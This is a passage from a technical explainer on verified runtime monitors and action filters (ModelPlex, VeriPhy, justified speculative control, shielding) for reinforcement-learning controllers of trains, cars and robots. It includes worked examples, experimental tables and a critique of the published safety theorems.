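which means that the robot still has room to continue at its present speed until the end of the cycle. This inequality needs no solution of the equation, and small sensor errors seldom affect it.

The relaxed monitor also tolerates large errors. If the robot starts 60 centimetres from the obstacle, drives at 25 centimetres per second and has a cycle of 0.22 seconds, the exact model puts it at 55 centimetres after 0.2 seconds. The relaxed monitor accepts any reading of at least half a centimetre, so a reading of 10 centimetres would pass despite being 45 centimetres off. This is still safe, because the robot has room left and the controller monitor will use the new distance. But the test would be of little use to a method that relies on model monitor failures to detect a wrong model.

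### Noisy sensors

An exact monitor is of little use with real sensors because measurement error would make it raise an alarm at almost every step. For example, if the car travels exactly 11 metres and its position sensor reports 11.01, the equation for $p^+$ is false and the monitor raises an alarm.

An engineer might respond by adding a tolerance to the monitor. Suppose each position reading is accurate to 0.1 metres and the speed is known exactly. The measured distance can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, so the monitor could accept anything from 10.8 to 11.2. It would still reject 11.5. However, if only the monitor has the tolerance, the proof no longer covers every step the monitor accepts. The train in the earlier example needs 29 metres of free track to accelerate safely from 10 metres per second. If it has exactly that much and travels 11.2 metres instead of 11, it has 17.8 metres left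 and needs 18 to stop. The tolerant monitor accepts the step, and the train stops 0.2 metres past $e$.

Mitsch and Platzer put the uncertainty into the model instead, so that the safety proof has to account for it. In their revised water tank, the controller sees a measured level $x_s$ within a distance $u$ of the true level $x$. The real inflow can exceed the chosen one by a factor $d$, and the clock can run slow by a fraction $c$. The controller part becomes

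$$x_s := *;\ ?(x - u \le x_s \le x + u);\ f := *;\ ?\Big(-1 \le f \le \tfrac{m - x_s - u}{d\varepsilon}(1 - c)\Big).$$

With a measured level one unit below the maximum and a cycle of one second, the original test permits an inflow of 1. If $u$ is 0.1, $d$ is 1.05 and $c$ is 0.02, the new test permits 0.84. This stricter test is accompanied by a more permissive model monitor, which passes if the measurements are consistent with some average disturbance and some average clock drift within the stated limits, and raises an alarm otherwise.

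*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* addresses the same problem, which is that a computer's measurements are always uncertain and its control is always imprecise. A 2021 patent, *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems*, describes a model with observable and unobservable variables. Its monitors are meant to tolerate sensor uncertainty and actuator disturbance, and to guarantee safety together with fallback controllers that respond when a check fails. The safety claim still includes the unobservable variables, but the run-time check must work without their exact values.

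Even a monitor that tolerates noise detects a deviation only after it has happened, and it cannot observe what the machine does between readings. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which accepts an action only if the invariant would remain true throughout the next cycle under every disturbance up to a stated bound. Suppose the tank has room for one more litre and the next decision comes within two seconds. The ordinary controller test permits an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1, the prediction monitor permits at most 0.4. Someone has to supply a correct bound, because no monitor can guarantee safety if reality can differ from the model by any amount between readings.

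### From arithmetic to machine code

Evaluating a monitor takes little computation. Mitsch and Platzer point out that the work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, since the computationally intensive quantifier elimination takes place before the machine starts. The remaining risk is in translating the formula into code. A programmer who copies it into Python can mistype a sign, and even a perfect copy computes with rounded numbers where the proof uses real numbers, so a test that is barely false in exact arithmetic can come out true.

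*Interval arithmetic* removes the rounding problem. The computer stores each quantity as a lower and an upper limit, and it accepts $x \le m$ only if the upper limit of $x$ is no greater than the lower limit of $m$. When the intervals overlap, the result is "unknown". If the robot needs at least 5.5 centimetres of free space to drive and the computed interval is 5.4 to 5.6 centimetres, the program treats the test as failed and stops the robot. This keeps the monitor sound but adds a few more false alarms.

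VeriPhy, the software that Bohrer and colleagues built around the relaxed robot monitor, extends the proof to machine code. From a model proved in KeYmaera X, it uses ModelPlex to derive a program that surrounds an untrusted controller, which can be any software, including a learned policy. The program checks each of the controller's decisions and substitutes a fallback action when the check does not clearly succeed. A separate checker, verified in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, rechecks the KeYmaera X proof, which takes 6.5 seconds for the robot example. VeriPhy then interprets the program in interval arithmetic with 32-bit integers, translates it into the language CakeML and compiles it with a verified compiler. If the real world violates the model's physical assumptions, the program reports this and hands control to other code, whose safety VeriPhy does not guarantee.

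The researchers tested the result on a commercial robot kit with a laser distance sensor. One of their two controllers was designed to switch to full speed near the obstacle. The program overrode it about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mainly because the robot read its distance sensor through Python. At 25 centimetres per second, the robot needs 5.5 centimetres of free space for driving during a 220-millisecond cycle, so the slow sensor software added more to its safety margin than the monitor's arithmetic did.

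The chain of proofs still rests on several assumptions. Users must trust the solver for real arithmetic and write the sensor and motor drivers themselves. The proof for the compiled program also assumes exact sensor readings. The robot's readings were off by up to 3 centimetres, so the researchers added a safety margin of about that size. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a page about the project, the team also tested the generated code in the simulator AirSim and later developed a new logical foundation that supports more kinds of models.

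*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to verify the controller's own code by combining proofs about Java programs with dL proofs about physical motion. The paper applies this logic to a Java controller that drives a car towards a stop sign. KeYmaera X alone cannot reason about Java features such as integer overflow. The approach suits software that stays fixed, which could include a handwritten action filter. A policy that changes with every training step would need a new proof each time, whereas a monitor only has to check the action the policy proposes.

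### Monitoring Autoware

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies these ideas to a much larger program that involves no learning. Autoware is open-source software for self-driving cars, and its controller node steers and accelerates the car along a planned path, given as a series of points. Ishii found the full model hard to prove because of its trigonometric functions, so he used a simpler model with coordinates relative to the car, in which the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration within certain limits. He proved this model in KeYmaera X and wrote the monitors by hand, following the ModelPlex approach.

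The monitors ran on recorded data from 163 simulated driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, once in a lightweight simulator and once in AWSIM, which models the vehicle in more detail. Ishii cut each recording into overlapping stretches that lead up to a target point. For each stretch, he compared the monitors' verdict with whether the car reached the target within a tolerance for position and speed. With a speed tolerance of 0.8 metres per second, the results were:

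| Simulator | Position tolerance | Passed, reached target | Failed, reached target | Passed, missed target | Failed, missed target | Initial condition false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 0.2 m | 83.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Lightweight | 0.05 m | 63.9% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| AWSIM | 0.2 m | 77.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 11.2% |
| AWSIM | 0.05 m | 43.7% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 12.7% |

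No stretch passed the monitors and then missed its target at any tolerance Ishii tried. He takes this as confirmation that the monitors are sound, but the proof does not strictly imply that every stretch that passes will reach its target. The theorem about reaching the target establishes only that some sequence of accelerations gets the car there, and a car can pass every check without choosing that sequence. Ishii also excluded stretches whose recordings ended before the car reached the target area, which may have removed some cars that stopped short. The absence of misses is therefore good experimental evidence about Autoware, but not a guarantee.

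Stretches that failed the monitors but still reached the target count as false alarms, at least with respect to reaching the target. In the lightweight simulator, they make up about 1 per cent of the successful stretches at a tolerance of 0.2 metres and about 9 per cent at 0.05 metres. Raising the speed tolerance to 3.2 metres per second does not reduce false alarms. The share of stretches that fail the monitors falls only from 6.8 to 6.0 per cent, while more of those stretches count as reaching the target. Some violations came from accelerations of up to 2.5 metres per second squared, above the limit of 1.5 that Ishii had assumed.

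Ishii ran the checks only after the simulations had finished. He considers them light enough to run while the car is driving, but leaves using them to enforce safety to future work. A filter for a learner has to enforce safety during the drive by rejecting an unsafe action before the car carries it out.

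## Filtering actions during training

An action filter must fit into the training loop without disrupting learning. Fulton and Platzer's justified speculative control (JSC) changes only the set of actions the learner chooses from, so it works with any algorithm that can handle a set that varies from state to state.

### One pass through the loop

JSC needs the previous state, the action taken there and the current state. At the start, the two states are the same and the action is "do nothing", which always passes the model monitor. Each pass first runs both monitors. The learner then uses its own rule to choose among the actions that pass the controller monitor, or among all actions if the latest change of state failed the model monitor. After the machine moves, the learner updates its estimates and the pass ends.

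With CM for the controller monitor, MM for the model monitor and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of all actions, the learner's choice at step $i$ comes from the set

$$\{a \in \mathcal{A} \;:\; \text{CM}(a, s_i)\ \vee\ \neg\,\text{MM}(s_{i-1}, a_{i-1}, s_i)\}.$$

Anyone who implements JSC should follow this definition and not the pseudocode in the same paper. The pseudocode never replaces the initial "do nothing" with the action just taken, so a literal copy would compare every movement of the machine with doing nothing. The model monitor would then probably fail as soon as the machine moved, leaving the filter inactive from the second step on.

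The pseudocode also assumes that at least one action always passes the controller monitor. The formal definition drops this assumption and ends the learning process when no action passes, but a real train keeps moving after its software stops. The train model avoids this problem because it always permits braking.

### Three control cycles of the train

In this example, the train has $A = 2$, $B = 4$ and $T = 1$, and is travelling at 10 metres per second with 50 metres left before $e$. The learner's policy is to accelerate whenever it can.

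| Cycle | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to brake now | Distance needed to accelerate first | Permitted actions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 m | 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 29 m | both | accelerate |
| 2 | 39 m | 12 m/s | 18 m | 37.5 m | both | accelerate |
| 3 | 26 m | 14 m/s | 24.5 m | 47 m | brake | brake |

Before the second cycle, the model monitor checks that the train has covered 11 metres and reached 12 metres per second, as the model predicts. Before the third, it checks that the train has covered another 13 metres and reached 14 metres per second. Both checks pass, so the controller monitor applies in both cycles. In the third cycle it removes acceleration, which leaves braking as the learner's only action. If the train continues to brake, it stops 1.5 metres before $e$. The filter would then permit one more second of acceleration, which moves the train 1 metre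 forward and leaves exactly the half metre it needs to stop again.

In the model, a braking cycle ends when the train stops, because the domain condition $v \ge 0$ does not let it continue. If the computer took its last reading at the end of the full second, the train would already have stood still with its brakes on for half a second. An exact model monitor rejects this, and JSC would lift the filter. Either the controller has to run again as soon as the train stops, or the model needs an extra case for standing still.

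The learner's update should also consider only permitted actions. After the second cycle, Q-learning revises its entry for accelerating at 12 metres per second, using the highest entry for the next state. The filter forbids acceleration in that state, so the learner has never tried it there and the entry for acceleration still has its starting value. If that value is high, as designers sometimes set it to encourage exploration, the learner will overrate the state and keep accelerating to reach it. Fulton and Platzer leave the update function open, so restricting it to permitted actions is up to the implementer.

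### Shields from temporal logic

JSC filters actions before the learner chooses one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls this *preemptive* shielding and compares it with *post-posed* shielding, in which the learner proposes any action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. The paper expresses safety requirements in linear temporal logic rather than dL. Linear temporal logic describes sequences of discrete steps with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".

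One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A designer supplies these requirements and an *abstraction*, a finite model that covers everything the real tank can do. Software combines the two into a game with 602 states, in which the controller chooses the valve setting and an opponent chooses the water level within the limits of the abstraction. The software computes the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to lead to such a state.

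The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws water. The train's acceleration test looks ahead in the same way, but here software derives the restriction without a loop invariant from an expert. The wear rule also depends on past actions, which a dL model would track with an extra clock variable. However, the designer has to divide continuous quantities into finitely many cases and show that the abstraction covers the real motion. The train's dL proof holds for every value of $A$, $B$ and $T$ and for every instant within a cycle.

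If the tank does something the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on, much as JSC lifts its filter after a model monitor check fails.

### Masking, fallback and random replacement

If the model is accurate, safety does not depend on whether the filter withholds unsafe actions or replaces them, or on which permitted action it substitutes, because the proof covers every run of the controller part, including runs chosen at random. These choices do affect how well the machine does its job and how easily the learner learns.

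The train has only two actions, so braking is the only possible replacement for a rejected acceleration. The designs start to differ when there is a third action. Suppose the train may also coast if it could still stop in time after one more second at its current speed. At 10 metres per second, coasting requires 22.5 metres and accelerating requires 29. With 25 metres left, the train may brake or coast, but not accelerate. Suppose also that coasting here yields 8 units of future reward and braking yields 4.

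*Offering only safe actions*, also called masking, lets the learner compare braking with coasting directly, and it can learn to take the 8. But the filter has to test every action, and the learning code has to accept a changing set of actions, which is awkward for algorithms that learn probabilities instead of a table. Suppose a policy gives 70 per cent to accelerating, 20 to coasting and 10 to braking, and the filter rules out accelerating. Hunt and colleagues advise against simply rescaling the other two to 67 and 33 per cent, because the actions would no longer come from the learned distribution, which may interfere with training. Using the rescaled probabilities in the learner's updates as well avoids the mismatch, but the learning code then has to take account of the filter.

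*Replacing a rejected action with a fixed fallback* needs only one test and one action known to be safe. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it also works with a policy that has finished training, since the policy does not need information about the shield. However, the fallback can be worse than other safe actions. Each attempt to accelerate turns into braking and earns 4, although coasting was available.

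Hunt and colleagues replace an unsafe action with one chosen uniformly at random from the permitted actions, so an attempt to accelerate earns an average reward of 6. They argue that with a fixed fallback, the learner cannot distinguish unsafe actions from the fallback and has no reason to avoid them. They think random replacement will probably teach the learner to avoid unsafe actions, because it makes their outcomes more variable.

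The train example supports only part of this argument. Variability itself does not affect the choices of a learner that maximises expected reward. The learner avoids accelerating because the average reward of 6 is less than 8. If the fallback were braking, it would have an even stronger reason to avoid accelerating, because the reward would be only 4. Hunt and colleagues are right about states in which the fallback is the best permitted action. In those states, proposing an unsafe action has the same expected reward as proposing the fallback, so the learner has no reason to prefer the fallback. This does no harm as long as the filter stays in place.

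When actions form a continuous range, a filter can also substitute the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this *projection*. If the train had 25 metres left and could choose any acceleration up to 2, projection would reduce a proposed acceleration of 2 to about 0.8. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, with five learning algorithms. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. Both tasks involve holding a system steady, so a safe replacement is often close to what the task requires. The result may not carry over to a train that has to reach its destination.

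Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) criticise random and fixed replacement of unsafe actions in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* because both ignore later consequences. A filter that acts only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck before it reaches its goal. Their filter predicts several steps ahead. If the learner's policy would become unsafe within that horizon, the filter simulates safe continuations, updates a temporary copy of the table of action values and chooses an action from the copy. In their grid-world experiments, even a short horizon could be enough to find the best path. The method needs a model that predicts rewards as well as safety, and a dL model does not predict rewards.

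### Which action gets the credit

With replacement, the learner may propose to accelerate and the filter may brake instead. When the train then receives a reward, the designer has to decide whether it should change the table entry for accelerating or the one for braking. Masking avoids this problem because the train always carries out the action the learner chose.

Alshiekh and colleagues always update the entry for the executed action, braking, which is correct because the reward did follow from braking. For the rejected action, accelerating, they consider two updates. The first assigns a penalty, which teaches the learner to stop proposing the action without an accident having to occur. The second assigns the reward that braking earned. The entry for accelerating then reflects what happens when the learner proposes it and the filter intervenes, which is accurate for the learner and filter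 together but badly wrong for the learner alone. If an engineer later removed the filter, the learner might rate accelerating and braking equally just before $e$. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the filter on after training in both cases, because even a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action.

Their learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, such as accelerate, coast, brake. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list, so if the learner's first choice is unsafe, the shield uses its next safe choice instead of an arbitrary fallback. The learner can update the entries for all rejected actions at once. In a grid world where a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent, only the version with three ranked actions and no penalties found the shortest path. Versions that proposed a single action or used penalties settled on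 longer paths.

Krasowski and colleagues found the opposite in their pendulum and quadrotor tasks, where subtracting reward whenever the filter intervened improved training. In principle, a penalty should not change which permitted action is best, since it lowers only the value of proposals that the filter would reject anyway. In practice, a neural network that learns to avoid one action near the edge of the safe region may also lower its value estimates for similar, permitted actions. Staying away from the edge helps in some tasks, such as hovering a quadrotor, but hurts in others, such as when a robot's shortest path runs along the edge.

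Hunt and colleagues credit the reward to the action the learner proposed, even if the filter replaced it. Their filter sits outside the learner and acts as part of its environment, so the learner receives the new state and the reward with no sign that its action was replaced.

### Convergence to the best safe policy

This view of the filter leads to a theorem about what the learner eventually finds. Let $E$ be the original environment, with rewards $R$. Hunt and colleagues define a second environment $E'$ that behaves like $E$ with the filter built in. Its reward function is

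$$R'(s,a) = \begin{cases} R(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is safe in } s,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{n(s)} \displaystyle\sum_{a' \text{ safe in } s} R(s,a') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of safe actions in state $s$. The transition probabilities change in the same way. An unsafe proposal in $E'$ thus has the average effect of the safe actions.

Two lemmas connect the environments. The first states that a policy that proposes only safe actions behaves identically in both, since the filter never intervenes. The second states that every policy in $E'$ has a safe counterpart in $E$ with the same transition probabilities and expected rewards. The counterpart takes the probability that the original policy gives to unsafe actions and spreads it evenly over the safe ones. For example, if a policy gives 70 per cent to accelerating, 20 to coasting and 10 to braking, and accelerating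 is unsafe with 25 metres left, its counterpart there coasts 55 per cent of the time and brakes 45 per cent. Together the lemmas imply that the highest reward attainable in $E'$ equals the highest reward that any safe policy can attain in $E$.

Theorem 2 states that if a learning algorithm converges to the best policy in $E$, then the same algorithm with the filter converges to the best safe policy. As written, this does not follow, because the filtered learner operates in $E'$, and success in one environment does not guarantee success in another. For example, an algorithm could ignore its experience and always return the same policy, which happens to be the best one for $E$. This algorithm satisfies the condition of the theorem. Suppose the reward does not account for crashes, so that this policy accelerates with 25 metres left. With the filter on, the algorithm keeps proposing acceleration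 forever and earns 6 on average, while a policy that coasts would earn 8.

The proof in the appendix shows only that the best safe policy is also optimal in $E'$. For convergence, Hunt and colleagues rely on the remark that an algorithm's existing guarantees still apply, because the filter changes neither the algorithm nor the learner. The remark is correct for guarantees that cover a whole class of environments that includes both $E$ and $E'$. Q-learning has such a guarantee for every finite Markov decision process, provided that it keeps trying all actions in all states and reduces the size of its updates at a suitable rate. The theorem holds if its condition is changed from "converges in $E$" to "converges in every environment of this class". Alshiekh and colleagues state their result this way, for algorithms that converge on standard Markov decision processes.

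They also require the rule for choosing replacement actions to stay the same throughout training, though it may be random and may depend on the state. Otherwise the learner faces an environment whose behaviour changes over time, and the usual convergence proofs do not apply. A controller monitor with fixed constants meets this condition if the learner observes every quantity that the monitor uses.

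"Best safe policy" also has a narrower meaning in practice than in the theorem. Hunt and colleagues define an action as safe if their checker accepts it, but a real monitor may reject some harmless actions. The learner then converges to the best policy that the monitor permits. The train's acceleration test excludes no safe actions, because it is as permissive as safety allows for the given control cycle. A model with a more cautious test could exclude the policy that an operator would prefer. The learner may also still propose unsafe actions when the outcome is just as good, so its policy is safe only when used with the filter.

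### The first cruise-control experiment

These results describe learning that goes on indefinitely, whereas Fulton and Platzer's first experiment tested JSC after limited training on their cruise-control model. They discretized gaps and relative velocities and trained one Q-learner with JSC and one without. They ran each learned policy from 12,848 initial states, leaving out those from which even full braking would lead to a crash. Each run ended with the follower crashing, losing track of the leader ("fall behind"), or settling at a steady following distance.

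| Training steps | Learner | Crash | Fall behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | with JSC | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | with JSC | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | with JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

Q-learning alone crashed from more than 80 per cent of the initial states, even after 100,000 steps. With JSC it never crashed, as the safety theorem predicts for an accurate model.

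Fulton and Platzer also write that JSC led to significantly fewer fall-behind states, but their table lists more than 12,000 with JSC and about 2,200 without. The sentence before this claim concerns behaviour during training, so they may have meant other counts, but the table gives only the results of the finished policies. JSC produced between three and seven times as many steady runs, though most of that difference disappears when runs that crashed are excluded. Of the remaining runs, between 2.2 and 3.7 per cent were steady with JSC and between 1.9 and 4.0 per cent without. The filter turned crashes into safe runs, but nearly all of those runs ended with the follower falling too far behind the car it was supposed to follow.

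A controller that always widens the gap would also never crash, and it needs no learning, so the absence of crashes does not show that a policy has learned its task. After 100,000 steps, the JSC policy succeeded from fewer than 4 per cent of the initial states. The experiment confirms that the filter prevents crashes, but it is weak evidence for Fulton and Platzer's claim that JSC makes learning more efficient.

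Part of the reason may be that neither learner had much training. Combining the initial states with the three actions already gives more than 38,000 table entries. If each training step is one control cycle, 100,000 steps update each entry fewer than three times on average. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary and leave better learning algorithms to future work. Hunt and colleagues later used a neural-network learner on another cruise-control task, with camera images as input. That learner earned more reward with a filter than without one.

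### Rewards derived from the model

A filter blocks unsafe actions but does little by itself to stop the learner from proposing them. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch considers frequent interventions undesirable and suggests also using the proved model for the reward. Unlike a penalty for crashing, this reward can signal danger to the learner before an accident becomes unavoidable, because the monitor accounts for the future consequences of an action.

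*Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch) turns the controller monitor from a yes-or-no test into a score. A condition such as $\theta \ge 0$ scores $\theta$, so the score is negative when the condition fails. An "and" takes the lowest score of its parts, and an "or" takes the highest. A true equation would score 0 and hide the scores of the conditions beside it, so the method ignores equations that are true. When an equation is false, its score is the size of the error, as a negative number.

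In the second cycle of the train example, accelerating scores 1.5, because the train has 39 metres and needs 37.5. In the third, it has 26 metres and needs 47, so the acceleration branch of the monitor scores −21. The braking branch scores −6, because it requires an acceleration of −4 and the chosen acceleration is 2. The monitor joins the branches with "or", so its score is the higher of the two, −6. The acceleration branch's score is in metres and the braking branch's is in metres per second squared, so they are not really comparable. Qian and Mitsch recognise this problem and let the designer rescale parts of the score, for instance to punish speeding more heavily than unusually strong braking. The rescaling must not change a score's sign.

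The researchers tried two main ways of using the score. The *logical constraint reward* adds the score to the ordinary reward only when the monitor's check fails, because also rewarding large safety margins could make the learner overcautious. *Potential-based* shaping adds the change in the score from one step to the next. Over a whole run these changes cancel out, except for the first and last scores, so in theory they do not affect which policy is best and therefore cannot correct a reward that favours speeding. They can still guide the learner towards the best policy sooner.

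The experiments used LongiControl, a simulated car on a road where the speed limit changes from 50 to 80, then 40 and then 50 kilometres per hour. The dL model came from a train protection system. Its central test requires the vehicle to slow to a given speed by a given point. This generalises the train's acceleration test, and the two are the same when the given speed is zero. The original reward penalised slow driving, energy use, jerky motion and speeding. Qian and Mitsch replaced the speeding penalty with scores from the monitor.

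In the first configuration, the model required the car to meet each new speed limit before the limit took effect. Training with the logical constraint reward converged after about 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for the original reward. The original learner used a learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Some of the resulting policies stayed below the limits, with a larger margin than the original policy. Others drove too fast where the next limit was lower than the current one and the car had to brake in advance.

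The second configuration deliberately used an odd rule, requiring the car to meet a speed limit only by the end of its zone, to test whether the model could steer what the car learned. With rescaled scores that emphasised speed, the car did aim for 80 kilometres per hour at the end of the 80 zone, and then entered the 40 zone too fast. The unscaled logical constraint reward and the potential-based version produced no monitor violations here and converged after about 1,750 and 2,250 epochs respectively. The original policy still scored highest on the original reward.

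Training with a reward derived from a proved model does not guarantee that the learner is safe, because it still trades the safety score off against speed and energy and can make mistakes while it learns. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a dL-based filter to handle the remaining violations. The filter would enforce the speed limits, and the reward would reduce how often the filter has to intervene.

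## What is guaranteed when the model is accurate

In their 2018 paper on justified speculative control (JSC), Fulton and Platzer state the filter's guarantee as a theorem. If the model describes the machine accurately, a learner that uses JSC stays safe from its first training step. The theorem as printed needs one more assumption about the model monitor.

### Accuracy and the theorem

Each control cycle has two parts. First the controller carries out an action $u$ in state $s$, which changes only the quantities it controls, such as the acceleration. Fulton and Platzer write $u(s)$ for the state immediately afterwards. Then the machine moves, and $E(s,u)$ is the state at the end of the cycle. With $[\![\alpha]\!]$ for the set of all pairs of states that a run of the program $\alpha$ connects, the model is accurate for the environment $E$ if, for all states $s$ and actions $u$,

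$$(s, u(s)) \in [\![\text{ctrl}]\!] \quad\text{implies}\quad (u(s), E(s,u)) \in [\![\text{plant}]\!].$$

Whenever the controller part of the model permits an action, the physical part must include what happens next. It may also include outcomes that never occur. The condition does not cover forbidden actions, so the model can be wrong about what a train does if it accelerates past the last point where that is permitted.

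The definition gives each action a single outcome. For an environment with random outcomes, Hunt and colleagues require the physical part of the model to permit every next state with a probability above zero, so a model that permits only 95 per cent of outcomes is inaccurate.

The theorem starts from a valid safety formula,

$$\models \text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe},$$

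and concludes that

$$u_i(s_i) \models \text{safe} \quad \text{for every step } i$$

of any learning process that starts in a state satisfying init and uses the two monitors derived from the formula. The symbol $\models$ before a formula means that it is true in every state, and after a state it means that the formula is true there. Braking and accelerating do not move the train instantly, so for the train the conclusion is simply that $x \le e$ at every step. The printed theorem lists only the valid formula as a hypothesis. Accuracy appears in its title and in the explanation below it, but the theorem would be false without it, since a real train with weaker brakes than the model's could pass $e$.

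Because $E$ gives only the state at the end of a cycle, the theorem guarantees safety only at the moments when the computer runs. In the cruise-control example, a car could lurch forward, hit the car ahead and drop back between two readings, even though both readings fit the model. To guarantee safety at every instant, the accuracy condition must hold for every state the machine passes through during the cycle. The safety formula needs no change, because its plant can stop at any moment.

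### The proof by induction

Fulton and Platzer give their proof in a technical report, CMU-CS-17-127, and explain that it relies on the loop invariant. The argument below also relies on the invariant, written Inv. Steps 2 to 7 repeat in every cycle.

| Step | Claim | Assumption it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_0$ satisfies Inv | safe start, and the proved formula $\text{init} \rightarrow \text{Inv}$ |
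| 2 | the learner has a permitted action in $s_i$ | available action |
| 3 | the chosen action $u_i$ passes the controller monitor | active filter |
| 4 | $(s_i, u_i(s_i)) \in [\![\text{ctrl}]\!]$ | correct state, sound controller monitor |
| 5 | $(u_i(s_i), s_{i+1}) \in [\![\text{plant}]\!]$ | accurate model |
| 6 | $s_{i+1}$ satisfies Inv | the proved formula $\text{Inv} \rightarrow [\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant}]\,\text{Inv}$ |
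| 7 | $s_{i+1}$ satisfies safe | the proved formula $\text{Inv} \rightarrow \text{safe}$ |

For the train, Inv means that the distance left is at least the stopping distance. In the earlier example with $A = 2$, $B = 4$ and $T = 1$, the train starts with 37.5 metres to spare, and two seconds of acceleration reduce this margin to 1.5 metres. The filter then permits only braking, which leaves the margin unchanged. By step 6, no permitted cycle can make the margin negative.

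If the safety formula is valid, the formula $[(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\,\text{safe}$ is itself an invariant, so the argument does not depend on finding a more convenient one. This formula is true at the start, remains true after each round, and implies safety because the loop may run zero times. An explicit condition such as the train's stopping distance helps people and theorem provers establish validity.

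Step 2 fails if no action passes the monitor. A proof of $\langle\text{ctrl}\rangle\,\text{true}$ shows that the controller part permits some action, but that action must also be on the learner's list. If an engineer gave a train's learner only coasting and accelerating, the learner could have no permitted action even though the model still allowed braking.

In step 4, the filter must reject a bad action before it reaches the motors or brakes, because a computer cannot undo a second of acceleration. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* proves that a fallback can recover from a controller violation if the wrong decision has had no lasting physical effect.

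### Why the model monitor must be complete

Step 3 requires an active filter, but JSC lifts the filter whenever the model monitor rejects the latest change of state. An accurate model permits every change that follows a permitted action. Soundness does not rule out the monitor rejecting such a change, because it guarantees only that the model permits every change the monitor accepts.

A model monitor that rejects everything is sound, but it gives a counterexample to the theorem as stated. JSC treats the model monitor as true at the first step, so the first action has to pass the controller monitor. From the second step on, the model monitor fails and the learner can do anything. Suppose the train is 26 metres from $e$ and moving at 14 metres per second, so that braking would still stop it in time. The learner accelerates instead, which leaves the train 11 metres from $e$ at 16 metres per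 second. Stopping now takes 32 metres, so the train will pass $e$ by 21 metres even if it brakes from then on. This happens even though the formula is valid, the start is safe, the model is accurate and both monitors are sound.

The missing assumption is that the model monitor is *complete*, meaning it accepts every change that the model permits, or at least every such change that the machine actually makes. The proof of a closely related theorem in Fulton and Platzer's 2019 paper has the same gap. They argue that either the controller monitor accepted the action or the model monitor rejected the previous change, and they rule out the second case on the ground that the model is accurate. But the paper defines the model monitor only by soundness, so accuracy alone cannot rule out that case. The paper's method keeps several candidate models and discards those that fail their monitors, so a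 false alarm could cause it to discard the accurate model.

For simple models, ModelPlex can meet the theorem's requirements. The train's differential equations have exact solutions, so each step of the derivation can be an equivalence. The loop also preserves equivalence, as long as the computer reads the state after every cycle and compares states one cycle apart. The theorem then holds for the train in exact arithmetic.

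Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic can also break the guarantee. A test such as $v^+ = v + At^+$ may fail in the last digit even when the train behaves exactly as modeled. Interval arithmetic that treats "unknown" as a failure is right for the controller monitor, which should reject doubtful actions, but wrong for JSC's model monitor, where a doubtful reading would lift the filter. The relaxed robot monitor from VeriPhy would suit JSC better in this respect. After a permitted action, it accepts every change that the exact model predicts, because it only requires enough room to finish the cycle.

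An engineer who trusts the model could also leave the filter on permanently. Step 3 would then always hold, and the proof would not need a model monitor. This is a drawback only when the model is wrong, because the learner could never try actions the model does not allow.

A corollary in the 2018 paper replaces the completeness assumption with the assumption that the model monitor accepts every change during the run. The filter then stays on, and a sound monitor confirms each physical change individually, so the guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate in general. But the computer can check a change only after it has happened, so the corollary covers only the run so far, while Theorem 1 is meant to cover the next cycle too.

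### Any learner, but not a bare policy

None of the seven steps in the proof uses the reward, the Q-learning table or the learner's rule for choosing actions. The learner only has to pick one action from a set, so the theorem holds however it chooses, even if the choice is malicious. Fulton and Platzer therefore apply the theorem to algorithms as different as Q-learning and A3C, which trains a neural network with several learners in parallel.

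This is also why the guarantee already holds at the first training step, when a neural network's weights are still random. Learning makes the train faster or more comfortable, but the safety proof does not depend on it. By contrast, Hunt and colleagues argue that a purely statistical guarantee for a finished policy would require an unrealistic amount of training data.

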